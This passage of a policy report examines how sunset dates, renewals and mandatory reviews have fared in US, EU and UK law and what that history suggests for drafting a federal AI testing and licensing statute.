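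The 2024 renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) both restricted and expanded surveillance. It permanently banned collecting messages that merely mention a target and required special approval for searches about politicians or journalists. It also extended collection to information about drug trafficking and to more kinds of companies. A House amendment to require warrants failed in a 212-212 tie, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026).

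The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The need for renewal may have encouraged the FBI to restrain itself. The 2024 law can't account for the whole decline, because it codified approval procedures that the FBI already used.

That renewal lasted only two years, and in April 2026 Congress began trying to replace it.

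| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Five years, with limited changes | More than a dozen House Republicans blocked it |
| 17 April | 18 months, with no changes | Failed in the House |
| 17 April | 10 days | Passed |
| 29 April | Three years, with limited changes and a ban on a government digital currency | Passed the House 235–191; the Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up in June |
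| 30 April | About six weeks | Passed the House 261–111 and became law |

*House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (KIOS, 2026) reports that House leaders added the digital-currency ban to win over members of their own party, even though the Senate's Republican leader had repeatedly said he wouldn't accept it. Democratic support then collapsed for a different reason. President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official and loyalist, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). The surveillance power expired partly because of this dispute over who would use it, even though both parties' intelligence leaders wanted it.

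Collection continued anyway because existing court orders stay in effect until their own expiry dates. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains this rule. The surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection in March 2026, and the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that this approval will end on 17 March 2027. Until then, companies must still cooperate and are still protected from lawsuits for doing so. After that, the government would generally need an order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It had almost 350,000 targets in 2025, so it would have to drop most of them.

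In November, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign messages collected, as Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports. He still wanted a quick renewal in case companies began refusing to comply, but his testimony made it harder to argue that Congress had to act in December.

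*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported on 18 November that supporters wanted to put the renewal of section 702 into the annual defense bill. Reform groups objected that members would get no separate vote on warrants. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged the administration to settle before January because the new Congress would write "a very different 702". Negotiators had not settled the question when Baratta's report was published, and section 702 was still expired in early December.

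Opponents of the program got further in 2026 than they could have with a permanent law, because they only had to block a renewal. But in eighteen years of end dates, Congress had not added a warrant requirement. It also spent months on short extensions without resolving the main disagreement.

### Security at chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards expired with less public attention. Congress created the program in a 2006 spending law with a three-year limit, then extended it repeatedly. It covered about 3,200 plants with chemicals that terrorists might steal or release. Each plant needed a security plan approved by the Department of Homeland Security, and federal inspectors checked whether the plant followed it.

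On 25 July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards program. Senators tried to pass the extension by unanimous consent, the usual shortcut for uncontroversial bills, but Rand Paul of Kentucky objected because he doubted that the program was necessary. Senate leaders could have held an ordinary vote, but that takes days and the August recess was about to begin. The program expired on 28 July, and Congress had not restored it two years later.

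From that day, inspectors had no right to enter a plant to check its security. The department also couldn't make companies report new stocks of dangerous chemicals, enforce the security plans it had approved, or check new workers against the terrorist watch list under the program. It estimated that it would have made about 160 inspections a month, or nearly 2,000 in the first year. Companies could still ask for advice through a voluntary program, and the fences and cameras they had installed remained in place, but nobody could require them to repair that equipment.

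The chemical industry had lobbied for renewal. Companies that had already paid for security didn't want competitors to save money by neglecting it, and they couldn't search the watch list themselves. So broad support, including from the regulated companies, is not enough to secure renewal. The program seems to have been too uncontroversial to get on the Senate's calendar, and Congress had no must-pass bill that week to which it could attach the renewal.

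### Cyber threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share information about cyberattacks with one another or the government. It does not require them to share. The Act was originally set to expire on 30 September 2025 and has lapsed twice since then.

The act first lapsed on 1 October 2025, when the government also shut down for lack of funding. A spending law ended the lapse on 12 November and extended the act to 30 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). The act lapsed again for a few days until the next spending law, signed on 3 February, extended it to 30 September. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) notes that this renewal also applied retroactively from the original end date.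 A third extension runs to 11 December 2026.

The first lapse seems to have had only a limited effect on how much companies shared, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. Companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections. That assumption would be riskier after several lapses, and by 2026 more depended on the act. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that industry groups consider the act essential to Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws with the help of AI.

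A long renewal has wide support. The House's version of the defense bill would extend the act through 2035, and 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the act, wants any renewal to address his concerns about free speech. Senate Democrats also voted in July against beginning debate on the defense bill.

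So the act has depended on spending bills, which have included three extensions. None has settled how long the act should last, and both lapses began on days when government funding also ran out. In early December, negotiators were discussing another stopgap into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. The act was due to expire on the same day as the existing funding.

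### Export controls without a statute

The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the government require licenses for exports of goods and technology with military uses. Congress let it expire several times, and the last lapse, in August 2001, was permanent. Exporters noticed little change because President Bush declared a national emergency and issued an executive order that kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. He and his successors renewed the emergency every year until Congress passed a new export control law in 2018.

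For several years the emergency law allowed much lower penalties than the expired act, and enforcement agents lost some of their police powers. But exporters still needed licenses, so neither those who wanted looser controls nor those who wanted stricter ones had to compromise. The disagreement lasted 17 years. Congress finally put the 2018 law in the annual defense bill and gave it no end date.

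Some senators considered a similar solution for section 702. In June 2026 the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap left by the lapse.

A president could preserve parts of an expired AI testing program too. Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409 needs no new statute, and export controls can restrict foreign access to a model. Forcing Northlight to give testers access before a domestic release would be harder, because the emergency law is for threats that come largely from abroad. An executive order therefore might not save the program, but government pressure on developers might not end entirely when the program expires.

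### What separates the outcomes

The table compares the five laws on four conditions that seem to affect renewal.

| Law | Does renewal bring in money? | Did the regulated companies want it? | Did a must-pass bill carry it? | What did a lapse cost at once? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug review fees | Yes | Yes | Yes, in 2022 | Would cost reviewers' jobs and delay approvals | Six renewals without a long lapse |
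| Section 702 | No | Mainly wanted legal protection | Yes, in 2023; undecided in late 2026 | Little, because court orders continued | Renewed until 2026, then expired |
| Chemical plant security | No | Yes | Not in 2023 | Inspections stopped | Expired |
| Cyber information sharing | No | Yes | Yes, but only for short extensions | Companies lost legal protection | Two lapses and three extensions |
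| Export Administration Act | No | Exporters wanted looser controls | Not until 2018 | Little, because of the executive order | Replaced by a permanent law after 17 years |

The fees made the biggest difference, mostly because the approval requirement did not expire with them. Drug companies pay for faster decisions because they can't sell a new drug until it is approved. If the requirement had expired too, some companies might have welcomed a lapse. This fits the bargaining model, in which a side's strength depends on how well it can tolerate the outcome if no agreement is reached.

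Company support helped in every case, but it couldn't overcome a determined senator when there was no other bill to attach the renewal to. Attaching it to a must-pass bill solved that problem for cyber information sharing. But such bills run late and attract other disputes, and their managers often prefer a short extension to an argument about the substance.

The harm from a lapse also has to be immediate and visible. The agencies that used section 702 could describe the harm that would come after March 2027, but members of Congress could see in June 2026 that collection continued. The chemical program's lapse did harm from the first day, but no attack followed to make voters notice it, and legislators rarely get credit for preventing accidents.

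### Whether an AI testing program would meet these conditions

A program funded from the general budget would have no fees to lose. The June 2026 House draft would have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation charge private auditors and large developers, on top of the $100 million a year from Congress. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan summary gives no end date for the fees. If ten large developers split a $100 million cost equally, each would pay $10 million a year. That is 2 percent of revenue for a company at the draft's $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The industry could therefore afford the fees, but under an access-only law it would have little reason to want to pay, because funding more testers wouldn't let developers release sooner.

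Licensing would create incentives like those in drug regulation. Northlight would want enough reviewers to get a quick answer, so it would lobby to renew the fees that fund them. If only the fees expired, the end date could therefore help a licensing system last, so opponents of licensing should check carefully which part of a bill expires. S. 2938 might create similar pressure by accident, because its ban on release could outlast the testing program, and developers would then need Congress to revive the program.

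Developers might also support an access-only program because government testers can use classified knowledge of cyberattacks and biological weapons that companies don't have, much as only the government could check workers against the watch list. A company that takes testing seriously may also want its rivals to bear the cost. Congress could give developers a stronger reason by protecting them from some lawsuits or from stricter state laws while the program lasts. The history of cyber information sharing suggests that the industry would then lobby Congress for renewal before the end date, though this would not guarantee a long renewal.

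Whether an extension can be attached to a must-pass bill depends largely on when the law expires. A sunset seven years after enactment could fall in any month, while one on 30 September would coincide with the end of the federal fiscal year, when Congress normally needs a spending bill. The extension could also go in the defense bill, since the National Security Agency already tests models under the June executive order. But attaching it to either bill would give legislators little chance to debate whether testing should become licensing. People on either side who want Congress to decide that question might prefer a separate bill, even at a higher risk of a lapse.

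The harm from a lapse is hardest to judge. Suppose Congress lets a testing law expire for six weeks, about as long as the first lapse in cyber information sharing, and Northlight releases a new model during the gap. Congress can restore a company's legal protection retroactively, but renewing the testing law would come too late to require a test before that release. The model may cause no visible harm for months, or ever, so Congress could face little pressure to renew the law when the lapse matters most.

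A transition clause like the one in section 702 would reduce this danger. It could, for example, let testers finish evaluations they had begun and extend the duty to give access by six months. But legislators would then have less reason to act by the original date, as they did in 2026, and might treat the later date as the real deadline.

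## How mandatory reviews have fared, and what makes a legislature vote

How much a review clause achieves depends largely on what it requires or allows. Some clauses require a legislature to consider a question, others require an official to report or decide, and a few let a review's conclusions change the law directly.

### A duty to consider: national emergencies

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 makes Congress itself responsible for reviewing national emergencies. When a president declares one, special powers in many other laws become available. A Senate committee had found four old emergencies still in force, one dating from 1950, and Congress wanted to keep new ones from lingering. Within six months of a declaration, and every six months after that, each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency, according to the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution,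 Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with emergencies.

Most mandatory reviews have not taken place. The Congressional Research Service's report *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes two early reviews, both in 1980, when the Senate Foreign Relations Committee considered the emergency over Iran and told the president that it saw no reason to end it. The committee's chair, Frank Church, had helped design the act. After that, the service found no public record of any review until 2005. Presidents have renewed the Iran emergency every year since 1979, so Congress should have reviewed it about 90 times by early 2025.

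Congress has settled on a weaker reading of the act, under which members may force a vote every six months but no vote is required. A federal appeals court accepted much the same reading in *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1987). Opponents of the trade embargo on Nicaragua argued that the emergency behind it had ended because Congress had missed its review. The court replied that the act gives members who want to end an emergency a chance to force a vote, and that the emergency continues if they don't.

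By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end a national emergency, and one became law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. Both chambers voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed both resolutions. The House voted 248 to 181 to override the first veto, 38 votes short of two-thirds.

### A duty to report: European review clauses

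In European Union laws, the duty to review usually falls on the Commission, which must report by a set date. The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) looked at 133 reviews from four Commission departments between 2013 and 2016. Of the 85 that the auditors checked for timeliness, 69 were late. The delays averaged just over a year, and the Commission rarely explained them to legislators. A similar delay would push the first reviews of general-purpose models under Article 112 of the AI Act from August 2028 to around September 2029.

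National governments that apply a law late or send their data late are partly at fault. Some deadlines are also unrealistic. Commission guidance says that an evaluation normally needs three full years of data, but the auditors found little connection between the kind of review a law required and the time it allowed. The laws were also often unclear about what they required, using terms such as "review", "review of all elements" and "report on the implementation and impact" that had no agreed definition.

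Of 88 completed reviews, 79 set out what the Commission meant to do next. But within six months of publication, Parliament had reacted to only 17 of 77 review reports and the Council to 27, judging by the agendas and minutes of their committees and working parties. The auditors accept that legislators may have used the reports later or in other settings. Of the 32 legislative initiatives in the Commission's plan for 2017, 27 built on an earlier review. So the Commission does use reviews when it wants a new law, although this figure doesn't show what share of reviews led to a proposal.

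One of the auditors' examples is relevant to AI testing. In November 2013, a Commission review of the rules for approving cars acknowledged that laboratory tests might not represent real driving, and that cars might therefore pollute more on the road than the limits allowed. The Commission's impact assessment for a new proposal on vehicle pollution, published two months later, didn't take this into account. In September 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognized the official test and cut emissions while it lasted. The review had identified the weakness that made this fraud possible, though it couldn't have revealed the fraud itself.

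### A report that led to a law: British surveillance powers

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs how the police and intelligence agencies intercept and collect communications, has a better record. Section 260 required the home secretary to prepare a report on the act between May and November 2022. In the report, published the following February, the Home Office (2023) concluded that the act had broadly achieved its aims but that there was a case for "immediate legislative change" to limited parts. An amending act became law in April 2024, fourteen months after the report. Its explanatory notes (*Policy background*) attribute the changes to this review and a follow-up by the lawyer Lord Anderson.

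The speed probably came more from the British system of government than from section 260. The department that wrote the report also wrote the bill, and its government had a majority in the House of Commons and controlled most of the timetable. An American department that delivered the 360-day plan in S. 2938 would have no such advantage.

Who does the reviewing also matters. The Home Office consulted the agencies and police forces that use the powers, and most of the resulting changes were ones they wanted. The 2024 act put lighter safeguards on collections of personal data in which people have little expectation of privacy, such as news archives, and extended warrants for such bulk data from six months to twelve. It also lets the government order certain technology companies to give notice before changing a service in ways that would reduce lawful access to data. One change added a safeguard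 by requiring agencies to get a judge's approval to examine some large datasets that other organizations hold.

Lord Anderson was independent, but he didn't choose the questions for his review. His *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) gives its purpose as considering the Home Office's specific proposals, and the campaign group Privacy International made the same point about its scope in *PI's submission to the Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. The overview of the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* (2024) records that he broadly endorsed the government's approach. A testing agency that reviews its own law could similarly find that it needs stronger powers, while a department close to the industry might find that testing is a burden. People who distrust the likely reviewer have reason to check who sets the terms of the review as well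 as who conducts it.

### A duty to decide: air-quality standards

The Clean Air Act sets the ozone deadlines described earlier for areas that miss a national air-quality standard. It also requires EPA to review each standard every five years and revise it as appropriate. Each review must end in a decision, even if the decision is to change nothing. If EPA misses the five-year deadline, the act lets anyone bring a citizen suit after giving the agency 60 days' notice.

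EPA has missed the date often, sometimes by decades. The table shows its decisions on the health standards for three pollutants.

| Pollutant | First standard | Later decisions | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 1978 | Tightened 2008, kept 2016 | 30 years |
| Sulfur dioxide | 1971 | Kept 1996, tightened 2010, kept 2019 | 25 years |
| Particles | 1971 | Revised 1987, 1997, 2006 and 2012, kept 2020, tightened 2024 | 16 years |

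A lawsuit can force an overdue review, as it did for EPA's limit on lead in air. EPA began a review in the 1980s and never finished it. In 2004 the Missouri Coalition for the Environment and residents of a town with a lead smelter sued, and a federal court ordered EPA to reach a decision by September 2008. The court later allowed a few more weeks, and on 15 October, the last permitted day, EPA cut the limit from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter. The judge hadn't told EPA to tighten the standard, but thirty years of research on how lead harms children had accumulated, and EPA would have had a hard time defending the old limit in a published decision with reasons.

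The sulfur dioxide case shows the limit of this remedy. Environmental groups and several states sued to make EPA revise its standards because of acid rain. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1989), the appeals court in New York held that a judge could order EPA to make a formal decision about revision, but couldn't order it to revise. EPA then decided against a change. When it also kept the health standard in 1996, another appeals court found that it hadn't properly explained why short bursts of the gas, which can set off asthma attacks, weren't a public health problem. The court sent the decision back to EPA, which didn't issue a stricter standard until 2010.

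So courts can enforce the date and demand adequate reasons, but the agency still has much room to decide the outcome, as the fine particle standard shows. EPA kept the annual limit at 12 micrograms in December 2020, under President Trump, and lowered it to 9 in February 2024, under President Biden. In November 2025, with Trump back in office, EPA asked a court to strike down the lower limit.

If an AI testing law set a date for deciding whether to require licensing, a lawsuit over a missed date might take too long to be useful, since the lead case took more than four years to produce a new standard. A hammer clause has the advantage of needing no lawsuit, but a duty to decide is more even-handed because it leaves both answers open.

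A comparable suit against Congress can't succeed, because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules of procedure and protects members from lawsuits over their legislative acts. Even if a statute requires the House to vote by 15 October, a judge can't order it to, although a judge can order EPA to decide by that date.

### A review with the power to tighten: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gives its member countries the power to act on its reviews. At least every four years, panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. The countries then consider whether to adjust the treaty's limits. They should try for consensus, but if that fails, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing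 and the developed countries. An adjustment binds every member, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. It normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary sends out formal notice.

The power covers only chemicals already on the treaty's lists. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only countries that ratify it and can take much longer. Members agreed in October 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, but the United States didn't ratify that amendment until 2022. By contrast, an adjustment from November 1992 was in force for everyone by the following September.

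Members adopted adjustments in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018, each time by consensus. The original treaty required members only to halve their use of CFCs, the main group of chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. The 1990 adjustment required developed countries to end production by 2000, and the 1992 adjustment brought that date forward to the start of 1996, except for essential uses. In 2007 members brought forward the end date for a group of CFC substitutes by about ten years. The 2018 adjustment mostly loosened the rules slightly, to allow the servicing of older fire-protection equipment.

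The US Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 require EPA to speed up the domestic phase-out of a chemical if the Montreal Protocol's schedule becomes stricter. This is in effect an escalation trigger, with the finding made at an international meeting.

The procedure does not deserve all the credit. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, they found substitutes faster than many people expected, and a fund paid developing countries' extra costs. Some experts assessed the damage while others could report whether replacements existed, so members had a fair idea of what a tighter limit would cost. An AI review that covered dangerous capabilities but not safeguards would give officials only the first kind of information. Still, the protocol's members settled the hardest legal question, whether limits could change without a new treaty, before they knew how strict the limits would become.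 The Commission's power to change the compute threshold in the EU AI Act resembles an adjustment under the protocol in this respect. Turning a testing law into a licensing law is closer to adding a new chemical, and many legislators would want to vote on it.

### Forcing a vote: fast-track procedures and base closings

Most bills in Congress die because a committee never takes them up or because the Senate can't end debate. A fast-track procedure removes these obstacles. It usually sets a deadline after which the committee loses control of the bill and members can bring it to the floor, and limits debate, which rules out a filibuster. It often bans amendments too. Under the National Emergencies Act, a committee has 15 calendar days, and the chamber should vote within three days after that.

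A law can guarantee a vote to approve something or a vote to stop it, and this choice of default matters more than the timetable. Trade agreements are the best-known example of a guaranteed vote to approve. Under a series of laws that began in 1974, the president submits a bill to carry out an agreement, and Congress votes on it without amendments. If the bill fails, the agreement doesn't take effect in American law.

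Congress chose the opposite default for closing military bases. By the late 1980s the Pentagon wanted to close many of them, but it had closed no major base for about a decade, because members protected the jobs in their districts. Two laws, passed in 1988 and 1990, took the choice of individual bases away from Congress. Under the 1990 version:

1. The secretary of defense proposes a list of closings, based on published criteria.
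2. An independent commission holds hearings and can add or remove bases.
3. The president accepts or rejects the whole list, and can send it back to the commission once.
4. Congress has 45 days to pass a joint resolution rejecting the whole list. Otherwise the secretary must carry it out.

All five base-closure lists, from 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005, took effect. The first four closed 97 major bases. Members of Congress forced a vote on rejecting each list and lost badly, by 43 to 381 in the House in 1989 and by 85 to 324 in 2005. The commissions also changed some of the Pentagon's choices. In 2005, for example, the commission removed the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, from the list.

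The voting thresholds help explain the record. A president who had accepted a list could veto a resolution against it, so opponents needed two-thirds of both chambers. If everyone voted, 34 senators or 146 representatives could save the list. If the rule had required approval, the list would have needed 51 senators and 218 representatives. Opponents also had to reject the list as a whole, and most members had no base on it.

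Other commissions have fared worse. A 2018 law set up a similar process for closing and replacing veterans' hospitals. The Department of Veterans Affairs published its recommendations in March 2022, but in June a group of senators from both parties announced that they wouldn't support confirming the commission's members, and the process ended before anyone voted on a list. Congress also turned down the Pentagon's requests during the 2010s for another round of base closings. Members of Congress accepted base-closing commissions when they broadly agreed that some bases had to close but disagreed about which ones. With AI licensing, they disagree about whether to have it at all. If a commission's licensing plan took effect unless Congress rejected it, opponents would object, with some justification, that this was a way to pass a law with only 34 senators, since that is enough to sustain a president's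 veto of the rejection.

### What *INS v. Chadha* took away

For decades Congress had an easier way to stop an official from using a delegated power, called the legislative veto. Many laws allowed one or both chambers to cancel an official's action by a resolution that never went to the president, so Congress could delegate broadly and still make the final decision.

The Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and an immigration judge let him remain because deportation would cause him hardship. In December 1975 the House passed a resolution to cancel the decisions that let him and five other people stay, with no recorded vote and no action by the Senate or the president. The Court held that the resolution changed people's legal rights and was therefore legislation, which has to pass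 both chambers and go to the president. Justice Byron White, in dissent, counted nearly 200 laws with some kind of legislative veto.

According to *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, the 1976 act let Congress end a national emergency without the president's signature. In 1985 Congress replaced that power with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The change seems to have mattered in 2019, when the House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end the border emergency. Those votes would have been enough under the original act. Senator Charles Mathias had argued that the change would make little difference, since a president and Congress who disagreed would reach the same impasse either way.

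A drafter who wants Congress to keep control of a testing law has two lawful options. The law can delay a stronger power until Congress approves it by joint resolution, as S. 2938 does for changes in coverage, or it can let the power take effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it, as with military bases. A clause that let the House alone, or a committee, cancel the Secretary's licensing rule would be invalid. A court might then have to decide whether the licensing power survived without the clause, and both supporters and opponents of licensing would have reason to dislike that uncertainty.

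The second option gives Congress less control than it seems to. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress overturn new agency rules with a fast-track vote in the Senate, but the president normally vetoes a resolution against his own administration's rule. By the end of 2024 Congress had overturned 20 rules under the act, nearly all of them left by the previous president and overturned soon after a new one took office. An AI licensing rule that a president supported would probably be safe until the next president took office.

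### How a chamber switches off its own fast track

Fast-track rules are written into statutes, but they work as rules of the House and Senate, so either chamber can modify or ignore them, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The House does this easily. When its Rules Committee writes a resolution setting the terms of debate for another bill, it can add a sentence that suspends the fast track, and the House can adopt the resolution by a simple majority.

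For example, the House switched off the Medicare procedure in 2008. That April it also suspended the deadline for voting on a trade agreement with Colombia that President Bush had submitted under the fast-track law. In June 2021 it switched off the emergency procedure for a resolution by Representative Paul Gosar to end the COVID-19 emergency. Two days later Gosar introduced an identical resolution with a new number, and the House had to pass another rule that covered every resolution on the subject.

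In 2025, House leaders put off a vote on tariffs by changing how days were counted. Trump had declared an emergency over drugs coming from Canada and used it to impose tariffs. The law gave members a vote on the emergency after a set number of calendar days, so on 11 March the House adopted House Resolution 211, which provided that the days left in that year's session would not count as calendar days for this purpose. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 304* (2025), a proposal, would have struck out that section. Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026) describes two more such resolutions, in April and September 2025, which protected the emergency behind Trump's worldwide tariffs from a vote until 31 January 2026.

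On 10 February 2026, House leaders tried to stop the count of days again, until the end of July. Three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat the rule that would have done so. One of them, Kevin Kiley, complained in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Calendar Days* (2026) that the House was being asked to "legislate a fiction that a day is not a day". The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canadian emergency, a year after Trump had declared it. In *The House Votes to Rein in Trump’s Canada Tariffs*, the Council on Foreign Relations expected the resolution to pass the Senate, where a similar one had passed 51 to 48 in April 2025, and then to be blocked by a veto. The article quotes a Republican who disliked the tariffs but saw a vote against them as "a political thing", since the veto was coming anyway.

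The fast track had some effect, since leaders had to keep finding majorities to suspend it and eventually couldn't. But that took eleven months, and each suspension was a few lines in a rule about other business, which members of the majority party normally support out of loyalty. A drafter could require a separate recorded vote on any suspension. The House could waive that requirement too, although doing so openly might embarrass a few more members.

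The Senate has a harder time avoiding a required vote. It usually changes the timetable by unanimous consent, so one senator who wants the vote can object and insist on the statutory procedure. A determined majority could still get around the rules by setting a new precedent, but senators are reluctant to do that because the other party could use the precedent later. This protection may not help a licensing proposal that needs approval, since the House alone can stop it by switching off its own fast track. The House could not have stopped the military base closings that way, because its special procedure was for rejecting a list, and suspending it would only have made the closings more certain.

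## Combining the devices in one law

A drafter who puts several of these devices into one law has to choose dates for them, which is hard because AI changes so fast. Researchers often track its progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, as METR does with its time horizon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that this length has been doubling roughly every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes. A year later a newer Claude model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that another could complete tasks of 12 hours.

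### How much AI may change between two dates

If task length doubles every four months, the first plan for permanent rules under S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would be due after about one year, or 3 doublings, and the testing program would end after seven years, or 21 doublings. The FRONTIER Act's review of its coverage thresholds could come as late as two years, or 6 doublings, after enactment. The U.S. House of Representatives text also delays any new threshold for at least 180 days after publication, or about 1.5 more doublings. The Act's emergency orders, which lapse after 45 or 90 days, are the only powers in these bills that expire within one doubling.

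GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) notes that the June 2026 House draft combined three years of preemption with an extension of the cyber information-sharing law through fiscal year 2035. The longer period is easier to defend, because the case for letting companies warn one another about attacks doesn't depend much on how capable the latest model is. The ban on state rules for developing AI is harder to defend, because 9 doublings could change what those rules need to cover.

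Four months is only one estimate. In November 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI models can complete doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. That figure is for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models then substantially exceeded both trends, but that it is unclear whether this is a new, faster trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

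The table shows how many times longer the tasks would become at each rate.

| Doubling time | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Anthropic) | 8 | 64 | 512 | 2.1 million |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 6 | 34 | 202 | 240,000 |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) | 4 | 19 | 80 | 27,000 |
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 3 | 8 | 23 | 1,400 |

The last column isn't a forecast. At the fastest rate, a 12-hour task would grow in seven years to about 25 million hours, or more than 12,000 years of full-time work, and nobody can time a person on a task like that. The faster rates also rest on only about two years of data. Shortages of chips, electricity or money could slow the trend, or AI systems that help build their successors could speed it up.

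The column is still useful to a drafter because it shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. The fastest and slowest rates differ by less than a factor of three after one year, and by a factor of about 1,400 after seven. A legislature therefore has some idea of what models will be like one year away, but almost none for seven years away. However, a short date can leave too little time to collect data for a review. According to European Commission guidance, an evaluation normally needs three full years of data, and by then the models in the first year's data would be 9 doublings old.

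### Four ways the clauses can interfere with one another

Preemption can outlast the federal duties that replace state law. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act bars new state obligations in three areas, even if the federal duties in those areas are not in force. Suppose Congress gives the duties a five-year expiry date without setting one for section 9, or a court strikes down the duty to publish a risk framework. Northlight would then have no federal duty to publish one, and no state could require it to. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws section 9 targets. The section would also bar the core of a Utah bill that failed this year, which covered safety plans and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). States could still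 protect minors and regulate companies that only use AI.

One sentence would close the gap: "This section applies to a subject only while this Act's duties on that subject are in force." Developers could reasonably ask for a grace period too, because without one, a court order that suspended a federal duty for a month would immediately bring back several different state rules. Trahan's proposed floor preemption would mostly remove the problem.

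A compute threshold that officials can only raise can weaken a capability trigger. If the government tests only models above the threshold, models below it are unlikely to set off the trigger. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at about 400 percent a year. Taken literally, this means that a capability that takes 10^26 operations when the law passes would take 4 × 10^24 two years later. An official might also raise the threshold to 10^27 to spare smaller companies, and models like Heron, at 3 × 10^26, would drop out of testing. Under the FRONTIER Act, it isn't clear that the official could undo a mistaken increase, because repealing the increase would lower the threshold.

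Short authorizations make it harder to hire testers and buy equipment. Suppose a program has money for three years, a new tester needs nine months to get a security clearance, and many testers start looking for other jobs six months before the end. The agency then gets 21 months of normal work out of 36. A $60 million secure computing center that lasts six years costs $10 million a year if the program continues, but $20 million a year if the program closes after three. Short sunset dates suit fast-moving technology, but they can leave the agency too weak to learn much before the authorization expires.

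A drafter can avoid some of this by putting the expiry date on the legal powers and funding the staff and laboratory for longer. Opponents may object that a permanent staff will lobby to renew its powers, which seems likely. Leaving out the expiry date doesn't solve the problem by itself. The FRONTIER Act, criticized in *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, has no expiry date, but it gives a new Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules and appropriates no money for the work.

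Finally, a trigger can depend on a testing program that has expired. Congress could add a permanent trigger to S. 2938 that starts licensing if the program finds that a model can disable a power grid. The program would end after seven years. The trigger would still be law, but Northlight would no longer have to show anyone its new model, and no program would be left to make the finding. Opponents of licensing could therefore block it by letting an obscure testing program lapse, without voting against licensing.

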